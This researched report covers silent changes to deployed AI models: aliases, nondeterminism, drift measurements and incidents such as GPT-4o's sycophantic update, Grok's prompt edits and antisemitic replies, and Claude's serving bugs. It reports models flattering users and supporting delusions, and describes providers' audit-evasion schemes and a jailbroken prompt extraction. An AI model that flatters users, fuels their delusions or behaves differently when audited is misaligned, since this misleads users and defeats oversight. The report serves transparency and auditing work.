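# Silent updates to deployed AI models and the case for verifiable version and output records

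## What can change in a deployed AI model while its name stays the same?

A deployed AI model is one that a company runs on its own computers and offers over the internet through a chatbot or an API (application programming interface, which lets other software send requests to the model). That company is the provider, even if someone else built the model. Users choose a model by name and know little else about it. The provider can retrain the model, rewrite its instructions or move it to cheaper hardware without changing the name. If outsiders cannot detect such changes, a published safety test may describe a system that no longer exists, and someone harmed by an answer may be unable to show what produced it. Researchers have proposed remedies ranging from public logs of model versions to cryptographic proof of which model ran.

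*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) defines a silent update as a change that "materially affects user-facing behavior without corresponding public disclosure". For scoring purposes, the disclosure must tie the change to a named version and an effective date, so a blog post announcing a friendlier model without either would not be enough. An unannounced edit to a safety filter also counts, even if the model's learned parameters stay the same. How large a change must be to count as "material" remains open, since the paper suggests thresholds only as illustrations.

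### One request, step by step

When someone asks a chatbot whether two medicines are safe to take together, the answer depends on the served configuration, meaning everything that shapes the answer at the moment of the request. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) point out in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* that providers update the parts of this configuration on their own schedules, often without changing the model's public name.

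The provider's software first looks up which version the name currently refers to. For example, OpenAI's chat-latest refers to the newest model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), the company updated the model behind that name four times between late June and late November 2026.

A router then sends the request to one of many machines, and the copies of the model on those machines may differ. *Ventor-QTest* (2026), a study of how to check hosted models, describes a pool in which most copies closely match the advertised configuration and a few differ substantially. The average answer from such a pool would look fine even though some users got answers from a copy that differs. Providers may also route requests by region or account type, or try a new version on some users first. Abraham and Bucknall found no provider whose responses disclose the route.

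The provider can also change the system prompt, the standing instructions that it places before the user's text and that the user usually cannot see. Because the prompt is ordinary text, changing it takes minutes. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) describes what was probably such a change in Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. In October 2025 the web version produced scores from 10 to 92 on a prompt that tested its willingness to validate ethnonationalist pseudo-science. Two weeks later the scores were between 70 and 75, although xAI had documented no new version. Scores through the API averaged 24.8 both times. Musk later shared a post citing internal sources about an update to the system prompts, but xAI published nothing official, so the cause remains an inference.

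Filters may screen the question before the model sees it. Microsoft's Azure service applies a content filter to OpenAI's models by default, and OpenAI's own API does not have that filter, so the same model can behave differently depending on who sells access to it. The system may then search the web or a document store and add what it finds to the text the model reads. The provider can change the search index, the ranking or the list of tools. OpenAI's healthcare configurations, which it sells under separate names, search a dedicated index of medical sources. A provider that switched to such an index but kept the old name would change the answer about the two medicines without changing the model.

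The request then reaches the weights, the billions of numbers that a model learns in training. The provider can replace them with retrained ones. According to DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026), the Chinese company did this with deepseek-v4-flash on 31 July 2026. It redid only the last stage of training and kept the model's name, architecture and size.

A provider can also compress the weights through quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits, for instance 4 instead of 16. This saves memory and speeds up the service, and average scores often barely change. *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning* (2026) found a drop of at most 3.1 percentage points across five open models. But the compressed model may answer different questions correctly even if its average stays the same, as *The Illusion of Equivalency* (Rababah, Qamar and colleagues, 2026) shows with simple arithmetic. If the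 original and compressed models each answer a share *a* of questions correctly, the share that both get right can lie anywhere between max(0, 2*a* − 1) and *a*. If each gets 60 out of 100 right, they might have all 60 correct answers in common or only 20. In the paper's tests on four open models, the set of correctly answered questions usually changed even where accuracy held up.

*Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Language Models* (2026) found far fewer changes in behaviour in models compressed to 8 bits than in those compressed to 4. Yet of the seven hosting companies that Abraham and Bucknall examined, only Together AI told customers which precision it used. This information matters most for open-weight models, which anyone may download and serve. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) lists quantization, safety wrappers and context windows (how much text a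 model can take in) among the things that differ between hosts selling a model under the same name.

The weights produce scores for possible next words, and sampling settings govern how software picks among them. Some APIs let the customer choose these settings. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra does not accept a custom temperature, which controls how random the choice is, so OpenAI controls that setting. An output filter may also block or replace the finished answer. DeepSeek's optional safety check, introduced in November 2026, reviews both the question and the answer and returns a refusal marker when it finds a risk. A stricter threshold for this check would turn some answers into refusals.

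### Aliases and snapshots

An alias is a name that the provider may point at a different version whenever it likes. A snapshot is a name that the provider promises will always mean one fixed version. DeepSeek's deepseek-chat was an alias, and an unusually well documented one. Between May 2024 and December 2025, a span of nineteen months, it stood for ten releases in turn:

| Date of change | Model behind "deepseek-chat" | Days until the next change |
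|---|---|---|
| 17 May 2024 | V2-0517 | 42 |
| 28 June 2024 | V2-0628 | 69 |
| 5 September 2024 | V2.5 | 96 |
| 10 December 2024 | V2.5-1210 | 16 |
| 26 December 2024 | V3 | 88 |
| 24 March 2025 | V3-0324 | 150 |
| 21 August 2025 | V3.1 | 32 |
| 22 September 2025 | V3.1-Terminus | 7 |
| 29 September 2025 | V3.2-Exp | 63 |
| 1 December 2025 | V3.2 | 144 |

In April 2026 DeepSeek pointed the name deepseek-chat at V4-Flash and announced that it would retire the name in July. Some of the updates were large, such as the March 2025 release, which raised the score on AIME, a mathematics competition, from 39.6 to 59.4. A researcher who queried deepseek-chat throughout September 2025 would have collected answers from three different models. None of these updates was silent, because DeepSeek published a version and a date for each. But software that called deepseek-chat received the new model without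 any change to its code, and its owner had to read DeepSeek's log to find out.

A name's format does not show whether it is an alias or a snapshot. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for a dated snapshot, while claude-sonnet-4-6, which also has no date in its name, is a snapshot. Only two of the nine providers that Abraham and Bucknall scored publish a central list of which snapshot each alias currently points to.

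The system around a snapshot can change even if the model's weights do not. Anthropic promises constant weights for each model ID, but it says that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change, occasionally with minor effects on behaviour. Ristea and Mavroudis looked for such changes at OpenAI by sending 11,600 requests to each of six model names between March and May 2026, always with the same prompt and settings. They read a field that OpenAI describes as identifying the backend configuration. The snapshot with the fewest different values, gpt-4o-2024-05-13, returned 37, while gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 returned 163. OpenAI does not document exactly what the field means, so these counts are evidence that the backend changed, but they do not show that each value corresponds to a different behaviour.

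### Why answers vary when nothing has changed

Models write one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) explains that the model scores every possible next token, and software converts the scores into probabilities and may then draw a token at random. If "yes" has a probability of 0.7 and "no" 0.3, the same question gets a "no" about three times in ten. Each token becomes part of the input for the next, so one different draw can change the rest of the answer.

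Setting the temperature to 0 removes the random choice, so the software always takes the token with the highest score. Answers still vary because computers keep a limited number of digits, which makes the result of a sum depend on the order of addition. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an example in which (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1.

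A server handles several users' requests together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is. The software adds numbers in a different order for different batch sizes, so the number of other people online can alter the last digits of the scores the model gives to tokens. When two tokens are nearly tied, that is enough to change which one scores higher.

The lab asked one open model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

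Such swaps affect few tokens but many complete answers. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) compared a small model's outputs when it processed prompts one at a time and in batches of 32. Batching changed 320 of 32,640 token choices in a common 16-bit number format and none in 32-bit arithmetic. On school mathematics problems, 53.8% of complete answers differed in at least one token before the researchers applied their own remedy. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) also measured slightly different amounts of variation on two types of graphics processor under the same settings.

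Providers could remove the batching effect with software that keeps the order of addition fixed. Thinking Machines Lab got 1,000 identical answers this way. However, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34%, which is a lot for a commercial service. Until providers accept that slowdown, one odd answer doesn't prove that a model was updated, because random sampling or a busy server could also have caused it. Only a pattern over many requests can distinguish these causes from a real change.

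### Hashes, signatures and commitments

Proposals for checkable records use a few cryptographic tools, including hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint that a public formula computes from a text or file of any length. Under the widely used formula SHA-256, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. The hosting company Replicate already identifies each deployment by a hash of its contents, so an evaluator can record exactly which one they tested.

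A digital signature is a value that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. If a provider signs the statement "version 12 gave this answer on 3 March" and someone later changes the 12 to a 13, the check fails. A valid signature shows who made the statement, but it doesn't show that the statement was true.

A commitment is a hash published now so that others can check later that a secret hasn't changed. A provider could publish the hash of its system prompt joined to a long random number, which stops outsiders from guessing the prompt. Two years later, it could give the prompt and the number to a court. If the court computes the same hash, the prompt is the one the provider committed to, without later edits.

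### Documented, undocumented and hidden changes

OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September 2026. Three days later, it fixed an image-encoding bug that had degraded the models' understanding of images. OpenAI kept the names the same, but it published the fix with its date and advised customers to rerun evaluations that used images. Although the change was documented, readers cannot tell from the name alone whether a test was run before or after the fix.

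Undocumented changes, like the shift in Grok 4's web answers, have no such public entry. These changes need not involve bad faith. Ristea and Mavroudis stress that ordinary maintenance, capacity management and gradual rollouts can all leave a name referring to a different system from the one somebody tested.

A provider could also hide a change deliberately. Ristea and Mavroudis describe a provider that learns which questions testers ask and tunes its new configuration to answer those as before. *Ventor-QTest* describes a provider that recognises probable audit requests, sends them to the faithful model and gives everyone else a cheaper one. Ristea and Mavroudis present their version as a threat to plan for, not as something they caught a company doing. Getting the same answers as last month to a well-known set of questions is therefore fair evidence against an accidental change, but a provider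 that had prepared for those questions would produce the same result.

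## How much have commercial models been measured to drift?

Drift is a measured change over time in the behaviour of a model offered under the same name. It became a public issue in July 2023, when *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) went viral. The paper compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 by giving them the same questions on subjects such as mathematics, programming, medicine and public opinion. In the revised paper, GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% in March to 51% in June. The share of its programs that ran and passed their tests without editing fell from 52% to 10%.

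OpenAI offered both versions under dated names, so the study measured how much one known release differed from the next. It did not detect a silent update. But a customer whose software used an alias could have moved from one version to the other without changing any code.

### Changed behaviour and lost ability

Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, disputed many readers' conclusion that the results showed GPT-4 had become less capable. They argued that a model can keep an ability but stop showing it in response to a particular prompt. Models acquire their abilities mostly in pre-training, which takes months and happens once per model. Companies regularly redo fine-tuning, the cheaper training that follows and shapes how a model responds. Behaviour is therefore likely to change much more often than ability.

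Narayanan and Kapoor also found a flaw in the mathematics test. In the paper's first version, all 500 numbers were prime, so a model that called every number prime would have scored 100%. They tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite". Neither version usually worked out the answer. A typical March response listed all the possible divisors and then stated, without testing them, that none divided the number.

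Chen and colleagues added 500 composite numbers to the revised test. Their results for GPT-4, split by type of number, come out as follows:

| Version of GPT-4 | Primes judged correctly | Composites judged correctly | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 97.6% | 70.4% | 84.0% |
| June 2023 | 2.4% | 99.8% | 51.1% |

The overall fall remains after the correction, but 51% is roughly what a model would score by answering "composite" every time. The March version did better than guessing on this set, probably because the new composites were easier. Chen and colleagues drew them at random, so about half were even, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor had left out every number with a factor below 30.

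The June version had also stopped showing its reasoning. The average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4, even though the prompt asked the model to think step by step. That request raised the March version's accuracy from 59.6% to 84.0% but left the June version's at 51%. This is strong evidence that a prompt which worked in March had stopped working by June, but weak evidence of lost ability, because the test didn't measure how well the June version would have done if it had written out the steps.

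The programming result changed more. The June version put formatting marks around its code, which chat windows use to display code but which are not valid Python. When Chen and colleagues removed everything except the code, GPT-4's success rate rose from 52% in March to 70% in June. The same answers therefore show a fall of 42 percentage points without this cleaning, or a rise of 18 with it. The update would have broken software that ran the output directly, but someone who cleaned the output first would have seen no harm and perhaps an improvement.

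Other changes do not depend on such details. GPT-4 gave an opinion on 97.6% of 1,506 survey questions in March and on fewer than a quarter in June. It directly answered 21% of a set of sensitive questions in March and 5% in June. With a prompt designed to get around its safety training, it answered 78% in March and 31% in June, a drop most people would call an improvement. On medical exam questions, its accuracy fell by only about four percentage points, but 12.2% of its answers changed.

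GPT-3.5's answers to 27% of the survey's opinion questions changed between March and June. When the researchers ran the same version twice, its answers differed on only 2.8% of questions in March and 7.0% in June, so chance alone does not explain the change. In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, co-author James Zou said it was very difficult to tell in general whether either model was getting better or worse.

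### Open models, where the version is known

Researchers can keep every version of an open-weight model, so they know exactly which weights produced each score. A 2026 audit compared twelve checkpoints (saved versions of a model's weights), three successive generations from each of the Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma families. The auditors asked each checkpoint the same 200 questions, using three prompt templates. The questions came from five tests of truthfulness, social bias, toxic language, stereotyping and needless refusal.

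The average change in score from one generation to the next was several times what the auditors' model of chance variation predicted. It stayed in the same range when they left out any one test or model family, or compared only models of the same size. The questions and prompts were fixed, so the new release is the natural explanation. But the audit covers only eight transitions, and four of its five tests departed from their standard form. A new generation is also a bigger step than most updates made under an existing name. The audit is a good reason to repeat a safety test after each release, but it doesn't measure how much closed models drift between releases.

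### Closed models under one name

To measure drift in closed models, researchers have to ask the same questions repeatedly and compare the answers. *ChatLog* (Tu and colleagues, 2023) began recording ChatGPT's answers to questions from 21 benchmarks, some monthly and some daily. According to Chen and colleagues, most of the shifts it found were below 5%.

In *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025), Cen, Ilyas and colleagues queried twelve models almost daily from July to November 2024. They wrote 573 questions and varied the wording to make more than 12,000. They spent $33,482, plus $11,300 in credits from OpenAI and Google. To compare free-form answers, they converted each one into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured its distance from the same model's average answer to that question.

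Some models' answers changed suddenly and stayed changed. GPT-4o's answers shifted around 2 October, when OpenAI moved the alias from the May 2024 snapshot to the August one. The changes on 3 and 24 September have no such explanation. The 3 September change appeared in several Claude and GPT models at once, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although the team was calling a dated snapshot of it. A change in the team's own software seems at least as likely a cause as two rival companies making changes on the same day, especially as the team switched to a different Perplexity model on that date. That day's change in content was small. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, began apologising before it declined to predict the vote.

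Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, measured a much larger shift. They had an AI model play a trusting user who was drawn to conspiracy theories or showed signs of mania, in 20-turn conversations with OpenAI's models. A fixed version of GPT-5 then graded the replies for harmful behaviour, such as flattery and support for delusions, and helpful behaviour, such as disagreeing or suggesting professional help. In mid-August 2025, gpt-5-chat-latest showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour. By early October, it showed clearly more helpful behaviour than harmful behaviour.

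The comparison rests on only 14 opening prompts, and the August results came from an earlier run of the test. But GPT-4o behaved about the same on both dates, so a difference between the two runs is unlikely to explain the whole reversal. The name gpt-5-chat-latest is an alias for whatever version ChatGPT currently uses, so when Kirgis and colleagues write that the version stayed the same, this is strictly true only of the name. The results also may not carry over to ChatGPT itself, because GPT-4o's average score for harmful behaviour in October was 12.7 per turn through the API and 7.4 on the ChatGPT website.

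*Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (Vasilyev, 2026) gives the closest look at what ordinary users receive. Twice a day from 13 September to 12 October 2026, five chatbot configurations scored 40 actions by US presidents from −5 to +5 and rated 15 possible reforms. Two runs of one configuration on the same day differed by an average of 0.27 to 0.55 points per action. Except at Mistral, answers given 25 days apart differed by 0.06 to 0.14 points more than answers given one day apart, so drift over most of the month was smaller than the ordinary variation between two runs.

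Against this quiet background, Vasilyev found three abrupt changes:

- **Claude Sonnet 5** usually gave January 2026 as the date when its knowledge ended. On six days in September it gave August 2026, and on those days its comments were 16% longer and it rated the reforms as less beneficial. A model's account of itself is unreliable, but the two changes came and went together, which suggests that Anthropic was serving a different model or configuration under the same name.
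- **Mistral's chatbot** moved to a new interface on 27 September. Its comments on presidential actions grew from 31 to 90 characters on average, and its stated confidence fell from 4.05 to 2.92 out of 5. Mistral had announced the new interface but did not state which model was behind it.
- **Claude Opus 5** became more neutral on five days between 15 and 21 September. Its share of zero scores rose from 0.3% to 8% at one setting and from 2.5% to 14% at another. It returned to normal on 22 September, the day Anthropic released Opus 5.5.

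Vasilyev picked out the five unusual Opus days after seeing the data, which makes a coincidence easier to mistake for a change. A second comparison, between all days before the Opus 5.5 release and all days after it, still showed a statistically significant difference on 11 of 12 measures. The cause is unknown, but Anthropic's published system prompt for Opus 5 had not changed since July.

Even a snapshot can start to behave differently. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that claude-sonnet-4-6, whose weights Anthropic promises to keep constant, began refusing two moral dilemmas about a vet between rounds of testing. A new safety classifier would explain this without any change to the weights, but the paper does not establish the cause. With a fixed allowance for reasoning, the model refused none of 480 such requests, while two other settings tested at about the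 same time produced 471 to 479 refusals. Because refusals also depended on these settings, anyone comparing refusal rates across dates would have to keep them identical.

### What OpenAI's system_fingerprint shows

All these studies infer changes from the models' answers. Ristea and Mavroudis instead logged system_fingerprint, OpenAI's backend identifier, in 69,600 replies between 11 March and 10 May 2026. They sent the requests in batches of 100 from one account and one internet address, with the temperature at 0 and a fixed seed (a number meant to make random choices repeatable), so any variation came from OpenAI's side.

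| Model name | Share of replies with the commonest value | Distinct values of the field |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 18.8% | 37 |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 14.8% | 77 |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 10.2% | 129 |
| gpt-4o | 10.4% | 137 |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 8.4% | 163 |
| gpt-4.1 | 7.2% | 223 |

For each of the six names, no single value appeared in as many as a fifth of the replies. Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that none of the names leads to a system stable enough to support a safety claim.

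That goes further than the data allow, because by Ristea and Mavroudis's own definition a name is unstable only if it leads to "materially different" configurations. OpenAI might produce a new value by updating its server software or adding another type of processor, with little or no effect on what users read. The analysis compares the field's values, not the replies. Ristea and Mavroudis also accept that anyone trying to identify a model from its answers would have to treat this variation as noise. The safer conclusion is that the serving setup varies constantly, and that an auditor cannot use the field to confirm that today's system is the one tested last month.

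The field did carry some information about versions. The alias gpt-4o shared 121 of its 137 values with the August 2024 snapshot, which it pointed to according to OpenAI's documentation. The May and November snapshots shared no values with any other name. If OpenAI had moved the alias to one of them, a customer logging the field would probably have noticed. OpenAI has since deprecated the field, meaning developers should stop relying on it, and its newer Responses API leaves it out.

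### How small a change could these studies detect?

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) reviews five studies of deployed models, including those by Chen and colleagues and Kirgis and colleagues. None states the smallest change it could have detected. Without that figure, readers cannot tell whether a small shift is noise, or whether a report of "no change" only means that the test was too coarse.

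When Chen and colleagues cleaned up the code, the programming test score rose from 52% to 70% between versions, a difference of nine problems out of 50. If the two versions were equally good and their results independent, a gap that large would still appear about 6% of the time. The fall from 52% to 10% in code that ran as written is far too large to be plausibly explained by chance.

The studies also count different things as drift, including wrong answers, changed opinions, refusals and shifts in wording. None of them supports the widely repeated claim that 91% of models drift within 90 days. A figure like that would need one definition of drift, a representative sample of models, and a measure of how much an unchanged model's outputs vary.

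A model can also change without its measured answers changing. Kaplan trained a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice, varying how much of it was subtly harmful, then asked the model about harmful requests, human oversight and its own interests. When the model reasoned before answering, it behaved the same as one trained only on correct advice, even when three-quarters of its training advice was harmful. With reasoning off, the same weights gave steadily worse answers as the harmful share rose. Kaplan caused this drift deliberately, so the experiment does not show that providers' updates have the same effect. But testing such a model only with reasoning on would have missed the drift, even though customers who turned reasoning off to save money would have received worse answers.

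## Which unannounced changes have come to light, and who found them?

The drift studies show that answers changed, but they rarely establish why. The causes have usually come out only after users complained and the company published a post-mortem explaining what went wrong. Since 2025, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic have all had to explain changes they had announced badly or not at all. These changes arose in different layers of the served configuration, some of which outsiders could check more fully than others.

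### Training: GPT-4o begins to flatter its users

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began replacing the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT with a retrained version under the same name, and finished the rollout the next day. The new version agreed with people far too readily, a fault known as sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

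The cause lay in the last stage of training, in which the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and the training software adjusts the model towards answers with higher scores. For this update OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, which people sometimes use to reward agreement. This and other changes had each looked like an improvement, but the company's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main signal that limited flattery.

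OpenAI tested the update before releasing it, with good results, and the small group of users who tried it in a comparison test seemed to like it. But the comparison relied on measures such as thumbs-up ratings and stated preferences, which were close to what OpenAI had just trained the model to maximize, so it was badly suited to detecting flattery. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave discouraged it. OpenAI released the update even though some of its expert testers had reported that the model felt slightly off.

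People at OpenAI noticed the change first, and users noticed within days. By Sunday 27 April, user feedback and internal monitoring had convinced the company that something was wrong. That night it edited the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. In less than a week, the name GPT-4o had covered at least three configurations: the old model, the new model with its original prompt, and the new model with the edited prompt.

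Outsiders could easily confuse the training changes with the prompt edit. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the system prompt before and after the rollback. According to Fortune (2025), Pliny found differences that could have caused the flattery. But OpenAI attributed the flattery to training and said its prompt edit was a fix, so some of those differences may have come from that edit. Only OpenAI had the reward signals, test results and testers' comments that could confirm the cause.

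OpenAI's first, shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback and did not mention the testers' doubts. OpenAI disclosed those doubts in a longer account on 2 May. It also admitted that it had not actively announced the update because it expected the effect to be subtle, and that its release notes had contained too little information. It promised to announce future updates to ChatGPT's models, "whether 'subtle' or not", along with their known limitations.

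### System prompts: three changes to Grok in five months

Users found the first Grok change by reading the chatbot's system prompt, which xAI let them see at the time. In February 2025 several people on X pointed out that the prompt contained an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Nolan (2025) reported in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* that xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin confirmed this and blamed an employee who had made the change without asking anyone. xAI then removed the line. Babuschkin took the episode as a sign that the system worked, and access to the prompt did let outsiders identify the exact line at fault. But the posts that Nolan quotes do not include the time of the employee's edit, so readers could not work out how many answers it had affected.

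The second change came at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, when the Grok bot that replies to posts on X began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The bot answers in public, so users noticed quickly and shared screenshots. xAI said the next day that an "unauthorized modification" of the prompt had bypassed its review process. VentureBeat, which printed the statement, noted that xAI did not reveal who was responsible or exactly what had changed. xAI promised tighter review and a 24-hour monitoring team. It also began publishing Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub so that the public could comment on every change.

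Less than two months later, on 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic replies and called itself "MechaHitler". Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) linked this to an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, which xAI had added over the weekend and removed that Tuesday. At the end of the week, xAI gave a different explanation, quoted at length in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). It said that an update to other code at about 11 p.m. on 7 July had brought old instructions back into use for 16 hours. xAI's staff experimented with the instructions and identified the lines responsible, including one that described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".

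In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, the software blogger Willison did not find that line anywhere in the history of xAI's published prompts, and pointed out that xAI updated the public copy by hand. Anyone relying on that copy to learn Grok's instructions on 8 July would have missed the line that xAI itself blamed.

A published prompt is thus the company's own account of its instructions, and outsiders have only weak ways to check it. They can ask the chatbot to repeat its prompt. If the reply matches the published text word for word, the model very probably had access to that text, but it may have found it by searching the web, which Willison thought possible in one attempt with Grok 4 Heavy, xAI's most expensive version. A match also doesn't rule out extra instructions that reach the model by another route, as they did in July. Chan, in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*,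 suggests attestation, a signed statement from the hardware showing that the prompt in use is the published one, though this might slow the service. Chan also notes that the risk framework xAI issued in August 2025, six weeks after the July incident, described no measures to prevent unauthorised prompt changes.

The public copy can also go out of date. In September 2026, xAI's GitHub page showed updates to other projects that month, but the last update to its published prompts was dated 18 November 2025. xAI had more likely stopped publishing its changes than left all those prompts alone for almost ten months, given how often it had edited them in 2025.

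Even so, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found that only xAI and Anthropic, of the eight companies it examined, published system prompts for their leading models. Anthropic's published prompts cover its website and mobile apps but not the API, and they leave out the descriptions of the tools Claude can use.

In late December 2025, reports emerged that Grok could generate sexualised images of minors. The European Commission opened proceedings and US state attorneys general demanded corrective action. Ristea and Mavroudis point out that it remains unclear which version of the model produced the images and which one xAI deployed to fix the problem. Prompts alone would not have identified either version.

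### Serving faults: three bugs in Claude

Anthropic faced complaints about declining quality long before it confirmed any fault. In April 2024, its employee Jason Clinton replied that every server loaded the same unchangeable model file and that the company saw no place "where drift could happen" (quoted in Willison, 2024). That August, Anthropic gave a similar assurance about Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the software that ran it (Willison, 2024). Outsiders couldn't check either statement. Both may have been true, but events the following summer showed that answers can change even when the model file stays the same.

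*A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) gives Anthropic's account of three overlapping bugs. From 5 August 2025, one bug sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a forthcoming, much longer context window. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests between machines made this error far more common. The share of misrouted requests peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August.

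Once the router had sent a user's message to the wrong type of server, it tended to send their follow-up messages there too. Some users therefore got a run of poor answers while others noticed nothing. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one misdirected message. On Amazon's Bedrock service, which also sells access to Sonnet 4, the share of misdirected requests to the model never rose above 0.18%. An evaluator who tested it there would probably have found nothing wrong.

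The second bug began on 25 August, when engineers misconfigured servers that used Google's TPU chips. The model sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Users saw Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and syntax errors in code.

The third bug affected the step that picks the next token. The serving software first narrows the choice to the most probable tokens, and Anthropic used an approximate method for this because it was faster. For certain batch sizes, a fault in the TPU compiler made this method drop the most probable token. A workaround that Anthropic had installed in December 2024 for a related problem hid the fault until engineers removed the workaround on 26 August. After that, the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

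Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but Anthropic did not connect them with that day's routing change. Its evaluations had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations, especially those users had not reported. Three bugs were producing different symptoms on different machines, so the reports seemed to contradict one another.

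On 9 September, Anthropic's status notice *Model output quality* (2025) gave the dates of two bugs and described the first as affecting a "small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests. Anthropic published the 16% figure in its post-mortem on 17 September, 43 days after the first bug began. The company thanked users for detailed reports that had helped it isolate the faults.

Only Anthropic could count the misdirected requests, and outsiders have to take its word that it never lowers quality because of high demand. The technical explanation is a little easier to test. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a reader who had examined Anthropic's test for the TPU fault and thought it was mainly a way to reproduce the fault. Such a test can show that the fault exists, but not which users got worse answers because of it.

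### The software around the model: Claude Code in 2026

In March 2026, users again began reporting that Claude had become worse. In April, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in Claude Code and two related products. Customers who called the models directly through the API were unaffected.

On 4 March Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium because long pauses made the program look frozen. It explained the change in a message inside the program, so this was not a silent update. Most users stayed on the new default, and some reported that the tool felt less intelligent. Anthropic reversed the decision on 7 April.

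The second change, on 26 March, was a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning so that the model has access to its reasons for each edit. Engineers meant to clear the older reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead, the program cleared it at every turn from then on, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. The faulty code passed human and automated reviews, and two unrelated experiments made the problem hard to reproduce inside the company. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause and released a fix on 10 April.

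Then on 16 April Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in final answers, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. Anthropic later ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and removed the line on 20 April. Opus 4.7 was released on the day the line was added, so anyone comparing the new model with older Claude Code results would have been measuring both changes at once.

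After the 2025 bugs, Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous checks on its live systems. Yet in 2026, neither its evaluations nor its employees' use reproduced the problems at first. It has since promised to have more staff use the exact public version and to run a broad set of tests on every change to Claude Code's prompt. It again credited users, especially those who posted specific examples that its engineers could reproduce.

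### Routing: a different model answers

On 2 September 2025, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that sensitive ChatGPT conversations would go to reasoning models within the next month. But users discovered for themselves that the change had begun. According to a user's timeline in *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, technical data from ChatGPT showed on 27 September that some messages were going to gpt-5-chat-safety, a model that OpenAI had not documented.

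Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, responded the next day in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced. He said OpenAI was testing a router that could switch models for a single message when a conversation touched on sensitive or emotional topics, and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. The Decoder pointed out that OpenAI had earlier presented the router as a safeguard for "acute distress", a much narrower category.

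Many of the people who objected were paying customers who had chosen GPT-4o. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* reported that they could not turn the router off or easily tell when it had switched them to another model. Some thought the substitute was worse, while OpenAI described it as more careful. Both could be right, since a model that handles distress more cautiously may also be worse at writing dark fiction.

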